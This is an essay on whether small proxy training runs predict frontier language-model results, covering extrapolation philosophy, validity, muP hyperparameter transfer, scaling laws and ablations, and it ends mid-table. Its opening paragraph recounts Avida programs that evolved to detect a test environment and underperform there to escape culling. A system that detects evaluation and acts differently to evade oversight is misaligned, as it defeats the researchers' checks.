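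Parke also disputes the idea that simulations cannot surprise their makers. In a computer program called Avida, small self-copying programs mutate and compete for processing time. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and killed any mutant that had improved. The population kept adapting because the programs had evolved to detect the test environment's inputs and perform worse when they found them. The researchers knew all the rules of Avida and still did not foresee this. Similarly, a developer who knows all the code and data for a training run, however small, does not know from them what the model will learn, so the run is worth doing.

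Boyd and Matthiessen (2023) attack Currie and Levy more directly in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*. They deny that experiments are generally better than observations. Astronomers cannot rearrange galaxies, but they can compare a group of active galaxies with a group of similar inactive ones, which gives them much of the benefit of random assignment in a medical trial. In some formal cases, observation can even distinguish between two causal hypotheses when an experiment can't, because intervening on a variable breaks its natural connection to its own causes.

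Boyd and Matthiessen recommend looking at features such as the clarity of the signal, how well the researcher understands the background, and how widely the conditions vary, rather than at physical manipulation. Proxy runs do well on some of these features and badly on others. Repeating a run with new seeds reduces noise, but it can't produce a signal if the small model only guesses at a benchmark's answers. To understand the background, a researcher has to know how many points guessing earns and whether the answers were in the training data. Small runs can cover a huge range of settings, but they leave out frontier scale, the condition that matters most. Boyd and Matthiessen point out that physicists sometimes observe the universe because it reaches energies that no laboratory can. A single frontier run is valuable for a similar reason, since researchers can learn things from it about large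 models that small experiments may never show.

Boyd and Matthiessen's argument is a weaker objection to Currie and Levy when one system stands in for another. Boyd and Matthiessen explicitly set aside the fact that researchers often manipulate one system to learn about another, because they are asking whether manipulation beats observation. For proxy runs, the main problem is inferring from one system to the other, and Currie and Levy address it directly by requiring that the two share focal properties.

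### Tanks and training runs compared

River tanks and proxy runs face the same basic problem, but their strengths and weaknesses differ.

A small training run can share much more with its target than a geologist's tank experiment can. The tank contains real water, but its sediment is too coarse and alfalfa stands in for trees. A small run can use the same code and tokenizer as the frontier run and train on a random sample of its data. In Currie and Levy's terms, that sample is a genuine specimen, although the small model is not.

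Even a random sample doesn't preserve the share of documents that have duplicates. Suppose that 10 percent of the documents in a large collection each have exactly one duplicate, and that a developer draws a random 1 percent of the collection for a small run. When a document with a duplicate lands in the sample, its duplicate has only a 1 percent chance of landing there too, so the share of documents with a duplicate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. A small run on this sample would make duplicates look harmless because the sample would contain hardly any. The developer can solve this problem by sampling each pair of duplicates as a unit.

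Geologists have better theory to work from than AI developers do. The Froude and Reynolds numbers come from the equations for moving water, so a geologist knows in advance which ratios matter and can often predict what will go wrong when one of them differs between the small model and the real river. Kleinhans and colleagues, for example, calculated how far surface tension disturbs the water. Developers know a training run in more detail than anyone knows a river, because the program specifies every arithmetic step, but nobody has derived from those steps a general set of equations for how a model's abilities change with its size.

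The contrast has exceptions on both sides. König and colleagues note that theory can support some experimental designs, citing work on choosing the learning rate and other hyperparameters, and geologists lack a convenient theory of bank strength. Still, a developer usually has to train larger models to learn about a scale effect.

Developers also have a better record of their target than river researchers do. Later floods destroy many of a river's sediment layers and old channels, but a developer who keeps the logs and checkpoints from a frontier run can compare a forecast from proxy runs with both the whole course of that run and its result. Outsiders seldom see these logs.

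A geologist who studies river bends in a tank can compare them with bends in dozens of natural channels. There are few frontier runs to compare small models with, and each has its own recipe. If a small model behaves differently from another company's large one, the cause could be size or any other difference between their recipes.

Training models at intermediate sizes partly makes up for this. A developer can follow one recipe from a few million parameters up to the frontier run, in steps as small as the budget allows, and check at each step whether the results match what the smaller models led them to expect. Engineers can't do the same with a tank that models the Mississippi, because they can't keep enlarging it until it is as big as the river.

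### What it means for a result to transfer

König and colleagues call a change in the recipe a *treatment*, and its effect is the difference it makes to the average outcome. A proxy run is informative in their strict sense if this effect is the same for the scaled-down recipe as for the target recipe:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Here τ is the effect, a is the treatment and y is the outcome, such as the loss or a benchmark score. The target recipe is ψ and the scaled-down recipe is ψ′.

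The equation compares effects, so it can hold even when the two models' outcomes are very different. In a hypothetical example, adding mathematical text lowers a small model's loss from 3.20 to 3.14 and a large model's from 1.90 to 1.84. The effect is −0.06 in both cases, so the result transfers exactly. If the large model's loss fell only to 1.87, the effect would be −0.03 and the equation would not hold, although adding the text would still have been the right decision.

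A developer also has to decide what counts as the same treatment in a small run and a large one. Five billion tokens of mathematics make up 5 percent of a run on 100 billion tokens, but only 0.05 percent of a run on 10 trillion. Adding the same number of tokens to both runs tests something different from adding the same share. The equation does not show which version is right, because that depends on whether the effect of mathematical text comes from its amount or its share of the data. If both matter, no single small run reproduces the treatment exactly.

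When an effect changes with scale in a regular way, researchers can fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to runs of several sizes and use it to predict the effect in a much larger run. Under the equation above, this would be a failure because the effects differ, even though the prediction may be correct. A more useful definition is that a conclusion *transfers* if it also holds for the target run, whether the conclusion is that an effect stays the same or that it shrinks by half. König and colleagues similarly remark that saying there is a scaling law usually means claiming that proxy experiments generalize across scale.

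### Four ways for a study to fail

König and colleagues adapt a scheme from the social sciences that divides the ways a study can fail into four kinds. Each concerns a different step between the recorded numbers and the conclusion about the model of interest.

*Statistical validity* requires that an estimate be reliable in spite of noise. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and a researcher trains n models with the mathematical text and n without it, the uncertainty of the difference between the two averages is about

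standard error = s × √(2/n)

Suppose the standard deviation between runs, s, is 0.01 and the true effect is also 0.01. With one run on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, which is larger than the effect. With 32 runs on each side, it falls to 0.0025, a quarter of the effect. Small runs use little enough compute to make this many repeats practical.

*Internal validity* requires that an observed difference in outcomes be caused by the treatment. Newer models from various companies may be trained on more mathematics and reason better, but they also have newer architectures and other new data. In a controlled comparison of proxy runs, only the mathematics in the training data differs.

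*Construct validity* requires that an experiment's treatment and outcome match the question. Privacy researchers, for example, want to know how much a model memorizes from text that it sees once during pretraining. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so many of them train a finished model on the sensitive text several times instead. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overestimate the risk. Repetition strengthens memorization, while models typically forget much of what they see once, early in a long run. These experiments measure a real effect in the right model, but their treatment differs from the one the researchers want to study.

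*External validity* requires that the effect also hold for the recipe the researcher cares about. König and colleagues call this the key threat to proxy models, largely because the experimenter can control the other three. The experimenter can run more seeds to improve the statistics, use a controlled comparison to identify the cause, and apply the original treatment and test to a small model. But no number of small runs can show whether a larger model would respond in the same way, which is why König and colleagues insist that only additional experiments at a larger scale can answer that question.

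They divide the threat further, into failures to generalize across scale and failures to generalize across recipes. Proxy runs have a good record of predicting pretraining loss at larger scales. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxy runs with a thousandth of its compute. Predictions have been less reliable when the recipe also changes. Several groups have reported that a scaling law for model size and data size holds only while the composition of the data stays the same. A developer who fits such a law and then improves the data may have to fit it again.

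The four categories are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A small model may answer a reading question correctly by picking the answer whose words most resemble the passage, while a large model works out what the passage means. Both models take the same test, so the outcome is formally the same. But the score measures word matching in the small model and comprehension in the large one, so a treatment that raises the small model's score may not improve the large model's comprehension.

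### From the existence of an effect to its exact size

The strict equation requires the same magnitude at both scales, but many decisions require less. The claims a developer might extend from a small model to a large one can be ranked roughly from least to most demanding.

| Claim from the small runs | Example | What must hold at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| An effect exists | Mathematical text changes the loss | The effect is not zero |
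| Its sign | Mathematical text lowers the loss | The effect has the same direction |
| The ordering of options | Mixture A beats B, and B beats C | The differences between mixtures keep their signs |
| The best setting | A share of 4 percent works best | The optimum stays put or moves predictably |
| The magnitude | A share of 4 percent lowers the loss by 0.03 | The effect keeps its size or changes predictably |

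Simple arithmetic explains why the less demanding claims are safer. The effect in the large run equals the effect in the small run plus some drift:

effect at full scale = effect in the small run + drift

The magnitude of an effect transfers only if the drift is close to zero or the developer knows how large it is. The sign transfers as long as the drift is smaller than the effect. If a treatment lowers the loss by 0.06 in a small model, a drift of 0.04 in the other direction means that it lowers the loss by only 0.02 in the large one, which is still an improvement. If it lowers the small model's loss by only 0.01, the same drift means that it raises the large model's loss by 0.03. Large effects in small runs are therefore safer to act on, as well as easier to detect.

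An ordering of ten data mixtures consists of 45 pairwise comparisons. If the gaps between mixtures drift slightly with scale, most pairs will keep their order, but those that were nearly tied may reverse. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the worst mixtures will stay bad, but much less confident about which of the top two will win. This often doesn't matter, because choosing the wrong one does little harm if the two are also nearly tied at full scale.

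Finding the best setting is harder when it lies on a continuous scale, as the learning rate does. A complete ranking of learning rates would identify the best one, but a developer tries only a few values and uses them to estimate where the loss is lowest. That point can move as the model grows. According to König and colleagues, the best learning rate usually decreases with model size, so copying it directly from a small run would be a mistake even if the small runs had located it perfectly. Small errors raise the loss only slightly because the curve of loss against learning rate is nearly flat at its lowest point. If the curve is roughly a parabola when the learning rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, missing the optimum by a factor of four raises the loss about four times as much as missing it by a factor of two.

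How much a developer needs to know depends on the decision. To choose between two mixtures that cost the same, the developer only needs to know which is better. If one requires an expensive license, the developer also needs to know how much better it is to judge whether the improvement is worth the price. Someone who wants to explain a finished model may start by asking whether textbooks can improve arithmetic at all. Small runs that show no improvement are weak evidence against this if the small models couldn't do arithmetic under any treatment.

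### The extrapolator's circle

All of these claims go beyond what the small runs establish, and the philosopher Daniel Steel has described a general obstacle to justifying such a step. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, discusses Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* and suggests that many problems in research on language models are really questions about the limits of extrapolation. Applied to training runs, the argument goes as follows:

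1. A developer wants to know the effect of a treatment in a frontier run but can only test it in small runs.
2. Small and large runs may differ in ways that alter the effect, so the developer may extrapolate only if the two are alike in the relevant respects.
3. To know that they are alike in those respects, the developer must know how the treatment works in the frontier run.
4. A developer who knows how the treatment works in the frontier run already knows its effect there and has no need of the small runs.

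Extrapolation would then be either unjustified or unnecessary. The argument poses an equal problem for medicine, where researchers test a drug on mice because they don't know what it will do in people.

The argument is weakest at its third and fourth steps, which treat knowledge of the target as all or nothing. If a developer can learn enough about the frontier run to justify the comparison without learning the effect itself, the reasoning is not circular. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to humans, accordingly sets two conditions for a good account of extrapolation. The account must explain how an inference can be sound even though the model and the target differ in relevant ways, and how one can establish that a model is suitable with only limited information about the target.

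Steel's answer, which the paper develops, is *comparative process tracing*. A researcher works out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the model, then compares the model with the target at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Francesco Guala had also stressed the importance of mechanisms for extrapolation. Suppose a chemical gives rats liver tumors because an enzyme converts it into a substance that damages DNA. A toxicologist has good reason to think damaged DNA is dangerous in humans too, but may doubt that human livers convert the chemical. Testing a sample of human liver tissue can settle this without exposing anyone to the chemical. The toxicologist then knows one fact about humans, which is much less than the chemical's full effect on them but enough to make the evidence from rats relevant.

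A researcher could try the same with training. Suppose mathematical text helps small models solve word problems by first improving their arithmetic. If the large model already does arithmetic almost perfectly without the extra text, the benefit will probably disappear. Testing an existing large model on arithmetic would show whether it does, and takes little compute.

In both fields, the method requires some knowledge of the stages, and researchers understand the internal workings of language models much less well than toxicologists understand the liver. The method also works better for explaining a finished run than for planning one. Researchers can check saved copies of the model after a run to see whether the intermediate stages occurred, but before the run they can only inspect earlier models, which followed different recipes. Khosrowi (2021), who builds on Steel's circle, argues that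 some kinds of extrapolation are substantially harder than others. Predicting what an untried change will do in a model that doesn't exist yet is surely among the hard ones.

A developer can check intermediate scales without knowing the mechanism, by repeating the same comparison at several model sizes and measuring how the effect changes. In another invented example, a treatment lowers the loss by 0.060 in a model with 10 million parameters, by 0.050 at 100 million and by 0.042 at 1 billion. The effect shrinks by about a sixth with each tenfold increase, so the expected reduction at 10 billion is about 0.035. If the reductions were 0.060, 0.040 and 0.020 instead, the next might well be zero. The smallest runs give the same result in both cases, so the developer needs the larger ones to see which treatment is worth keeping.

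Such a check might use five runs with the treatment and five without, each at a tenth of the target's size and with about a hundredth of its compute. Together, the ten runs would take about a tenth of the frontier run's compute. At the estimated cost of Grok 4, that is nearly $50 million, so developers can afford it for a few important decisions but not for every setting.

Intermediate runs narrow the gap on which the circle depends, but they don't close it. The developer learns about models close to the target and still has to assume that nothing new happens over the last tenfold increase in scale. Heller and colleagues could say how deep the water must be for scale effects on a wave to be negligible, because they knew which forces were involved. No one can state a comparable minimum size for language models in general.

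Past frontier runs offer some help with the last step. A company that used small runs to forecast the loss of its previous large model can check how close the forecast came. König and colleagues suggest that a research field can learn in the same way which assumptions tend to hold. They say scaling laws are already known to work fairly well for pretraining loss, but not necessarily for other outcomes. A record of such checks gives the developer evidence about what kind of system the target model will be before it is trained. This evidence is best for questions that companies have checked many times at full scale, and they have usually never checked a rejected option at that scale.

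## Scaling rules that keep small and large runs comparable

Hyperparameters that suit a small model can ruin the training of a large one. A *parametrization* is a set of rules for changing the hyperparameters with the model's size so that small and large models train in a similar way. It is roughly analogous to dynamical scaling, where engineers usually give a small model of a river the same Froude number as the real one. The large model should still end with a lower loss than the small one, and researchers use scaling laws to predict how much lower.

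### Why the best learning rate moves

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A model's *depth* is the number of layers, and its *width* is the number of values that represent a token inside a layer. Layers multiply these values by matrices of parameters, so in a model of width 4,096 a typical output value is a sum of 4,096 products.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 under the usual settings. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold over that range. At the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest one did very badly or failed to train.

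Their smallest example shows why. A network takes in one number, x, turns it into n hidden values using the weights U, and combines them using the weights V:

output = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) × x

At the start of training the weights are random, so the positive and negative products in the sum U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + UₙVₙ largely cancel. One training step then adds some multiple θ of each U to the matching V, which adds θ(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²) to the sum. The squares can't cancel because none of them are negative. If they average 1, the step adds about 256θ at width 256 and 4,096θ at width 4,096, so the same step changes the sum 16 times as much in the wider network.

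*Maximal update parametrization*, or μP, makes the effect of a step roughly independent of width by using separate rules for different kinds of parameters. The table shows what these rules require when the width grows by a factor of 16, from 256 to 4,096, in training with Adam, a widely used method for computing each step.

| Parameters | Spread of the initial random values | Adam learning rate |
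|---|---|---|
| Input table | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
| Output matrix | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

When width grows from 256 to 4,096, the usual settings already divide the spread of the initial weights in the hidden matrices by 4, so the important change there is to the learning rate. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error signal. The effects of these moves on an output value mostly add up, so the output changes in proportion to width times learning rate. If the best rate at width 256 is 0.0016, the product is about 0.41, and a rate of 0.0001 gives the same product at width 4,096. The developer can keep 0.0016 as the nominal setting and have the program divide it by 16.

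Lowering the learning rate for all parameters would not work. At a given learning rate, a training step changes the token embeddings by the same amount at any width, so with a much lower rate a wide model would hardly learn how to represent its tokens. This is why wide models tend to perform better under μP than under the usual settings, even with the best single learning rate.

### Tests across width

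In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a proxy of width 256, which had about 40 million parameters, and copied those settings to the large model. The search used 7 percent as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

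Yang and colleagues report two flaws in the comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the team had to train the μP model with higher-precision arithmetic because of numerical problems. The test shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller worked well, but some of the improvement in loss may have come from these differences.

A smaller test on German-to-English translation had better controls. The target had 40 million parameters and the proxy 4 million, and the same compute was enough for 64 trials on the proxy or 5 on the target. The team repeated the search 25 times for each method. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it, but at the 25th percentile the scores were 35.27 and 33.62, so the proxy helped mainly by making poor search results less likely. When the team copied settings from the proxy without the μP rules,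 training *diverged*, meaning the loss rose sharply instead of falling.

The scaling rules also worked for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. Settings found on a 13-million-parameter proxy gave it a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. The search for those settings used about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

A proxy is useful only if its best settings are close to the large model's even while its loss is still far from the large model's. Yang and colleagues found many such proxies but could not explain why the settings converge so much sooner than the loss. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across width appeared in 2026 and covers linear networks, which are far simpler than transformers. The case for using transfer on language models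 therefore still rests mainly on experiments.

In those experiments, settings that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely did not transfer well, because their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The other settings transferred reliably only from proxies above a minimum width, depth and training length, which the team put at roughly width 256, 4 layers and 5,000 steps.

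### Depth, batch size and duration

A frontier model is wider and deeper than its proxy, and it trains on more tokens in larger batches. Each of these differences can change the best learning rate.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied rules that shrink these contributions as the number of layers grows:

new total = old total + (layer's output) / m^α

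The rule divides each layer's contribution by m^α, where m is how many times deeper the model is than the proxy and α is between 0.5 and 1. Going from 2 layers to 128 makes m equal to 64, so each contribution shrinks by a factor of 8 if α is 0.5 and by 64 if α is 1. Ordinary μP does not scale the contributions with depth. In the experiments, only α = 1, called CompleteP, kept the best learning rate the same over this range. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP saved 11.8 percent of the compute compared with μP when each method used its best shape, and 34.4 percent in models with 179 layers.

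Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues got a different result in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). In their models, settings also transferred across depth with α = 0.5, and the largest model did slightly better with that value. They also found an error in how Dey and colleagues scaled a small constant in Adam, which Dey and colleagues have since corrected. The disagreement over α is unresolved and suggests that such rules can depend on details of a particular program.

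Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a rule for batch size and training length:

new learning rate = old learning rate × √(batch multiple / token multiple)

The reasoning is that each batch gives a noisy estimate of the right direction, and a larger batch averages out some of the noise, so larger steps are safe. Suppose a large run is 16 times wider than its proxy and uses 100 times as many tokens, in batches 25 times as large. The width rule divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by 16, and the new rule divides it by another √(100/25) = 2, for a total of 32. With α = 1, extra depth does not change the rate.

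The rule for training length is less certain than the rule for width. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps at a fixed batch size. That is an exponent of 0.5, but they cite an earlier study by Bjorck and colleagues that found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. For a run 100 times longer, the square root rule divides the learning rate by 10, while the earlier exponents give a divisor between 4 and 25.

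Training length also affects a common shortcut that König and colleagues call *under-training*, which means training the full-size model on fewer tokens. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate of a 121-million-parameter model, at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run never matched the start of the best schedule for a longer one. A short run tuned for its own length is therefore a poor preview of the early part of a long run.

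How well a learning rate transfers can depend on the size of the proxy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues copied learning rates from smaller proxies to a model with 483 million parameters. The rate from a 58-million-parameter proxy gave a slightly higher loss than the best rate would have, while the rate from a 136-million-parameter proxy gave almost the same loss as the best rate.

They then tuned 79 settings separately for different parts of a 50-million-parameter model. A model with one shared value for each setting needed 2.3 times as much training to catch up. After transfer to a run with about 420 times the compute, the advantage shrank to a speed-up of 27 percent. (One of their figures gives 32 percent at about 600 times the compute.) A gain of that size is still worthwhile, but they don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or the benefit is smaller in large models. They tested only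 one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that, according to recent research, μP transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* reports that the largest empirical study of μP reached 10 billion parameters. The published evidence is thus strong for moderate increases in size, but there is little of it for the largest increases, which a developer planning a frontier run would most like to make.

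### The scaling-law formula

Good settings don't tell a developer what loss the large model will reach. For that, researchers need a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues use the most common form:

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss of a well-tuned model with p parameters after training on d tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The first term, ε, is the *irreducible error*, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data. The exponents ι and κ determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

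In an invented example, ε is 1.7, both exponents are 1/3, and the parameter and data terms are each 0.9 for a small model, so its loss is 3.5. A thousand times more parameters divides the parameter term by 10. If the data stays the same, the loss falls only to 2.69, because the data term is still 0.9. With a thousand times more data as well, the loss falls to 1.88.

Since compute is about 6pd, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. One percent more parameters lowers the second term by about ι percent, and the matching one percent cut in tokens raises the third by about κ percent. At the best split the two effects are equal:

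ι × ζ/p^ι = κ × η/d^κ

Combining this condition with the fixed budget c gives three power laws:

p ∝ c^(κ/(ι+κ))

d ∝ c^(ι/(ι+κ))

L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ))

When the exponents are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute, which matches the usual practice of increasing them in proportion. The last formula shows how fast the reducible part of the loss falls as compute grows. In the example, the exponent is −1/6, so using a million times the compute reduces that part from 1.8 to 0.18.

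The best test of a scaling law is to compare its forecast with the result of the large run. DeepSeek's forecast for its 67-billion-parameter model passed this test over a roughly thousandfold increase in compute. With the exponents in the example, such an increase would cut the reducible loss by about two thirds, so a bad forecast could miss by a wide margin.

### How small models misled the first forecasters

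The two most influential studies of scaling laws disagreed about the best split between parameters and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that the earlier advice left a generation of language models, including GPT-3, with too little training data for their size.

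According to Lourie and colleagues, Tomer Porian and colleagues later traced the discrepancy to how researchers counted parameters, how long they warmed up the learning rate, and whether they tuned hyperparameters separately for each scale. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song also found that small-scale experiments had led to the discrepancy. Each of the choices Porian and colleagues identified distorts small runs more than large ones, so the discrepancy was a scale effect, in the terms of the tank experiments.

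In the models that Lourie and colleagues trained, the choice of which parameters to count greatly changes how much they appear to differ in size. The smallest model has a width of 64 and 2 layers. Its input table and output matrix hold about 3.2 million parameters each, because both need an entry for each of some 50,500 tokens, while its layers hold only about 0.1 million. The largest has a width of 1,024 and 16 layers. Its input table and output matrix hold 52 million each, and its layers hold 201 million. The largest model is about 46 times the size of the smallest if one counts every parameter, but about 2,000 times if one counts only those in the layers. Leaving out the input table and output matrix therefore makes models seem to grow much faster than they do, and Kaplan's result differed from Hoffmann's in that direction.

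Developers usually start training with a very low learning rate and raise it over the first steps, a phase called warm-up. A warm-up of 3,000 steps takes up most of a 5,000-step run but less than 1% of a 500,000-step run, so using the same warm-up length for every run puts the shortest ones at a disadvantage.

Lourie and colleagues are less worried about how parameters are counted. They fitted the law with six different definitions of a parameter, and each gave reasonable predictions of the loss. This does not contradict the earlier diagnosis, because two laws may predict the loss about equally well and still recommend different splits between parameters and data. The success of their own laws depended on the tuning.

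### Finding the law in tiny models

Many researchers had concluded from these problems that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues tested this with nearly 3,500 training runs at four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. Each run used a random combination of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and warm-up. The team fitted the scaling law to the best results at these sizes. They used models with 67 million and 134 million parameters to refine the method, and kept models with 268 million parameters for the final test.

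No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 random configurations at each size. With 64, the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. In the full experiment, the typical prediction error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and training length halved the forecast's squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate toward the end of training reduced it by 98 percent. The law was still recognizable without either refinement, but not when the team tried too few configurations.

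Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range about 72 percent of the time for the smaller model and 27 percent for the larger. Badly tuned small models have losses that lie above the true curve by varying amounts, enough to hide it. A margin of 0.1 bits is also loose compared with an error of 0.0045, so an accurate law takes far more than 4 tries.

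Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings really affect the loss. This *effective number of hyperparameters* fell toward one as the models grew. With γ effective hyperparameters and M random tries, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), ignoring noise between runs. By their calculation, 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters get as close to the best loss as about 14 tries with one or 860 with three.

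This helps explain why several methods of setting hyperparameters for large models work reasonably well. Lourie and colleagues go further and say that a well-tuned small configuration needs only a little adjustment as the model grows. Yang and colleagues' failed runs are a reason for caution, because even if a larger share of all possible settings works for a large model, the best setting for the small model need not be among them. Lourie and colleagues also tried to model how the whole relation between settings and loss changes with size, without consistent success, so their findings don't replace rules like μP.

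### Why long extrapolations fail

Going from 34 million to 268 million parameters is an eightfold increase, or about 64 times the compute when data grows in proportion. Lourie and colleagues found that their laws became unreliable when extrapolated much further than this. They fitted the formula several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because the estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. Small models' losses are so far above the irreducible error that they provide little information about its value.

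Lourie and colleagues calculate how errors grow in a simpler scaling law with no irreducible error term. With four model sizes, each twice the last, a loss that is 1 percent too high at the largest size, 34 million parameters, raises the forecast by about 1.6 percent for a model with 268 million parameters and about 5.2 percent for one with 1.1 trillion. Errors at the smallest size have nearly as much effect in the opposite direction, while errors at the middle sizes matter less.

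A developer should therefore put most of the tuning effort into the smallest and largest runs. Many extra small runs use almost none of the budget, but the largest runs use most of it. Lourie and colleagues derive a formula for dividing a budget this way but have not yet tested it.

### An architectural question at small scale

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small runs can settle a real design question by revisiting where to put a transformer's *normalization layers*, which rescale the values passing through them. The original 2017 design put them after each layer's output is added to the running total (post-norm), while most later models put them before the layer's computation (pre-norm). Researchers took about three years to settle on pre-norm, and one 2019 study still favored post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of training text.

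Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. They estimate that all the runs together used about as much compute as training a billion-parameter model 4.6 times. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and good settings became only slightly more common as the models grew. Pre-norm reached lower losses over the tested range.

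They judged the designs by loss because, in their runs, models with equal loss also scored about equally on several simple benchmarks, regardless of design. This method requires all the models to have the same training data, so it is unsuitable for comparing datasets.

Forecasts beyond the tested sizes depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error. Pre-norm stayed ahead if they did, but if each had its own, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because of its results near the tested sizes and because it was easier to tune, which is sensible given that the irreducible error is poorly known.

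Post-norm performed poorly even though it got four times as many configurations as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes, so lack of effort does not explain the result. But its law fitted less well, and Lourie and colleagues think further tuning would help. They also knew the accepted answer before they began. A harder test would be to apply the method to an open design question and then train both options at a much larger scale.

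## Improvements whose size depends on scale

Researchers measure what one component of a recipe contributes by running an *ablation*, in which they train models that differ only in that component and compare them. The component may be the *optimizer*, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, or part of the architecture. Most ablations use small models, and researchers usually infer that whatever helps a small model will help a large one by the same factor.

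*Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a 2-billion-parameter model on a small budget, uses small runs to estimate how much compute an optimizer would save in a large one. The team trained models of five sizes, from 0.17 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, and estimated that the optimizer Muon needs 1.19 times as much compute as its successor, MuonH, to reach the same loss. For a run of 1.68 × 10^22 operations, switching to MuonH would save about 16 percent of the compute. The team states that this assumes the factor stays the same at larger scale. That is a lot to assume, because the large run takes about 50 times the compute of the largest test run and has 700 tokens per parameter, while the test runs had 20.

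### Gains in loss and gains in compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old recipe needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. The paper lets f vary with C. If f is constant, a small ablation measures the gain correctly for every scale. If f grows or shrinks but stays above 1, a developer relying on the ablation picks the right recipe but misjudges the benefit. If f drops below 1 at larger scales, the new recipe is worse there and the developer picks the wrong one.

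The difference in loss is a poor guide to which of these is happening. In an invented example, the old recipe's loss is 1.80 + 1.20·C^(−0.15), where C is compute in units of the proxy run, and the new recipe always needs 1.4 times less compute to reach the same loss. The new recipe's lead in loss shrinks from 0.059 at C = 1 to 0.015 at C = 10,000, although the compute saving stays the same. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models, where one change to the attention mechanism lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.023. Such leads narrowed as compute grew, but the compute saving from this change rose at first, peaking at about 1.15× at an intermediate scale.

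Under the scaling-law formula, if two recipes have the same irreducible error and exponent and differ only in the coefficient, the better one saves the same share of compute at every scale. If the exponents differ, the gain changes as a power of compute, and the recipe with the better exponent saves more with each doubling. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) explains this distinction and reports simulations in which stronger optimizers raised the exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31, but these used simple regression models in which only the last layer learns. In language models, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) found nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, for Muon and the standard optimizer, AdamW, so Muon's advantage there looks constant. Muon reached a loss of 2.635 with 1.55 times less compute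 than AdamW.

An exponent that small also makes compute gains hard to measure. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the rule:

relative change in compute ≈ (relative change in loss) / exponent

With an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute. If poor tuning raises the loss by 1 percent, a gain of 1.4× shrinks to less than 1.2×.

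### Two recipes that trade places

Suppose a developer is choosing between two recipes with these scaling laws, again with C in units of the proxy run:

loss of A = 1.80 + 1.20·C^(−0.15)

loss of B = 1.70 + 1.40·C^(−0.15)

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
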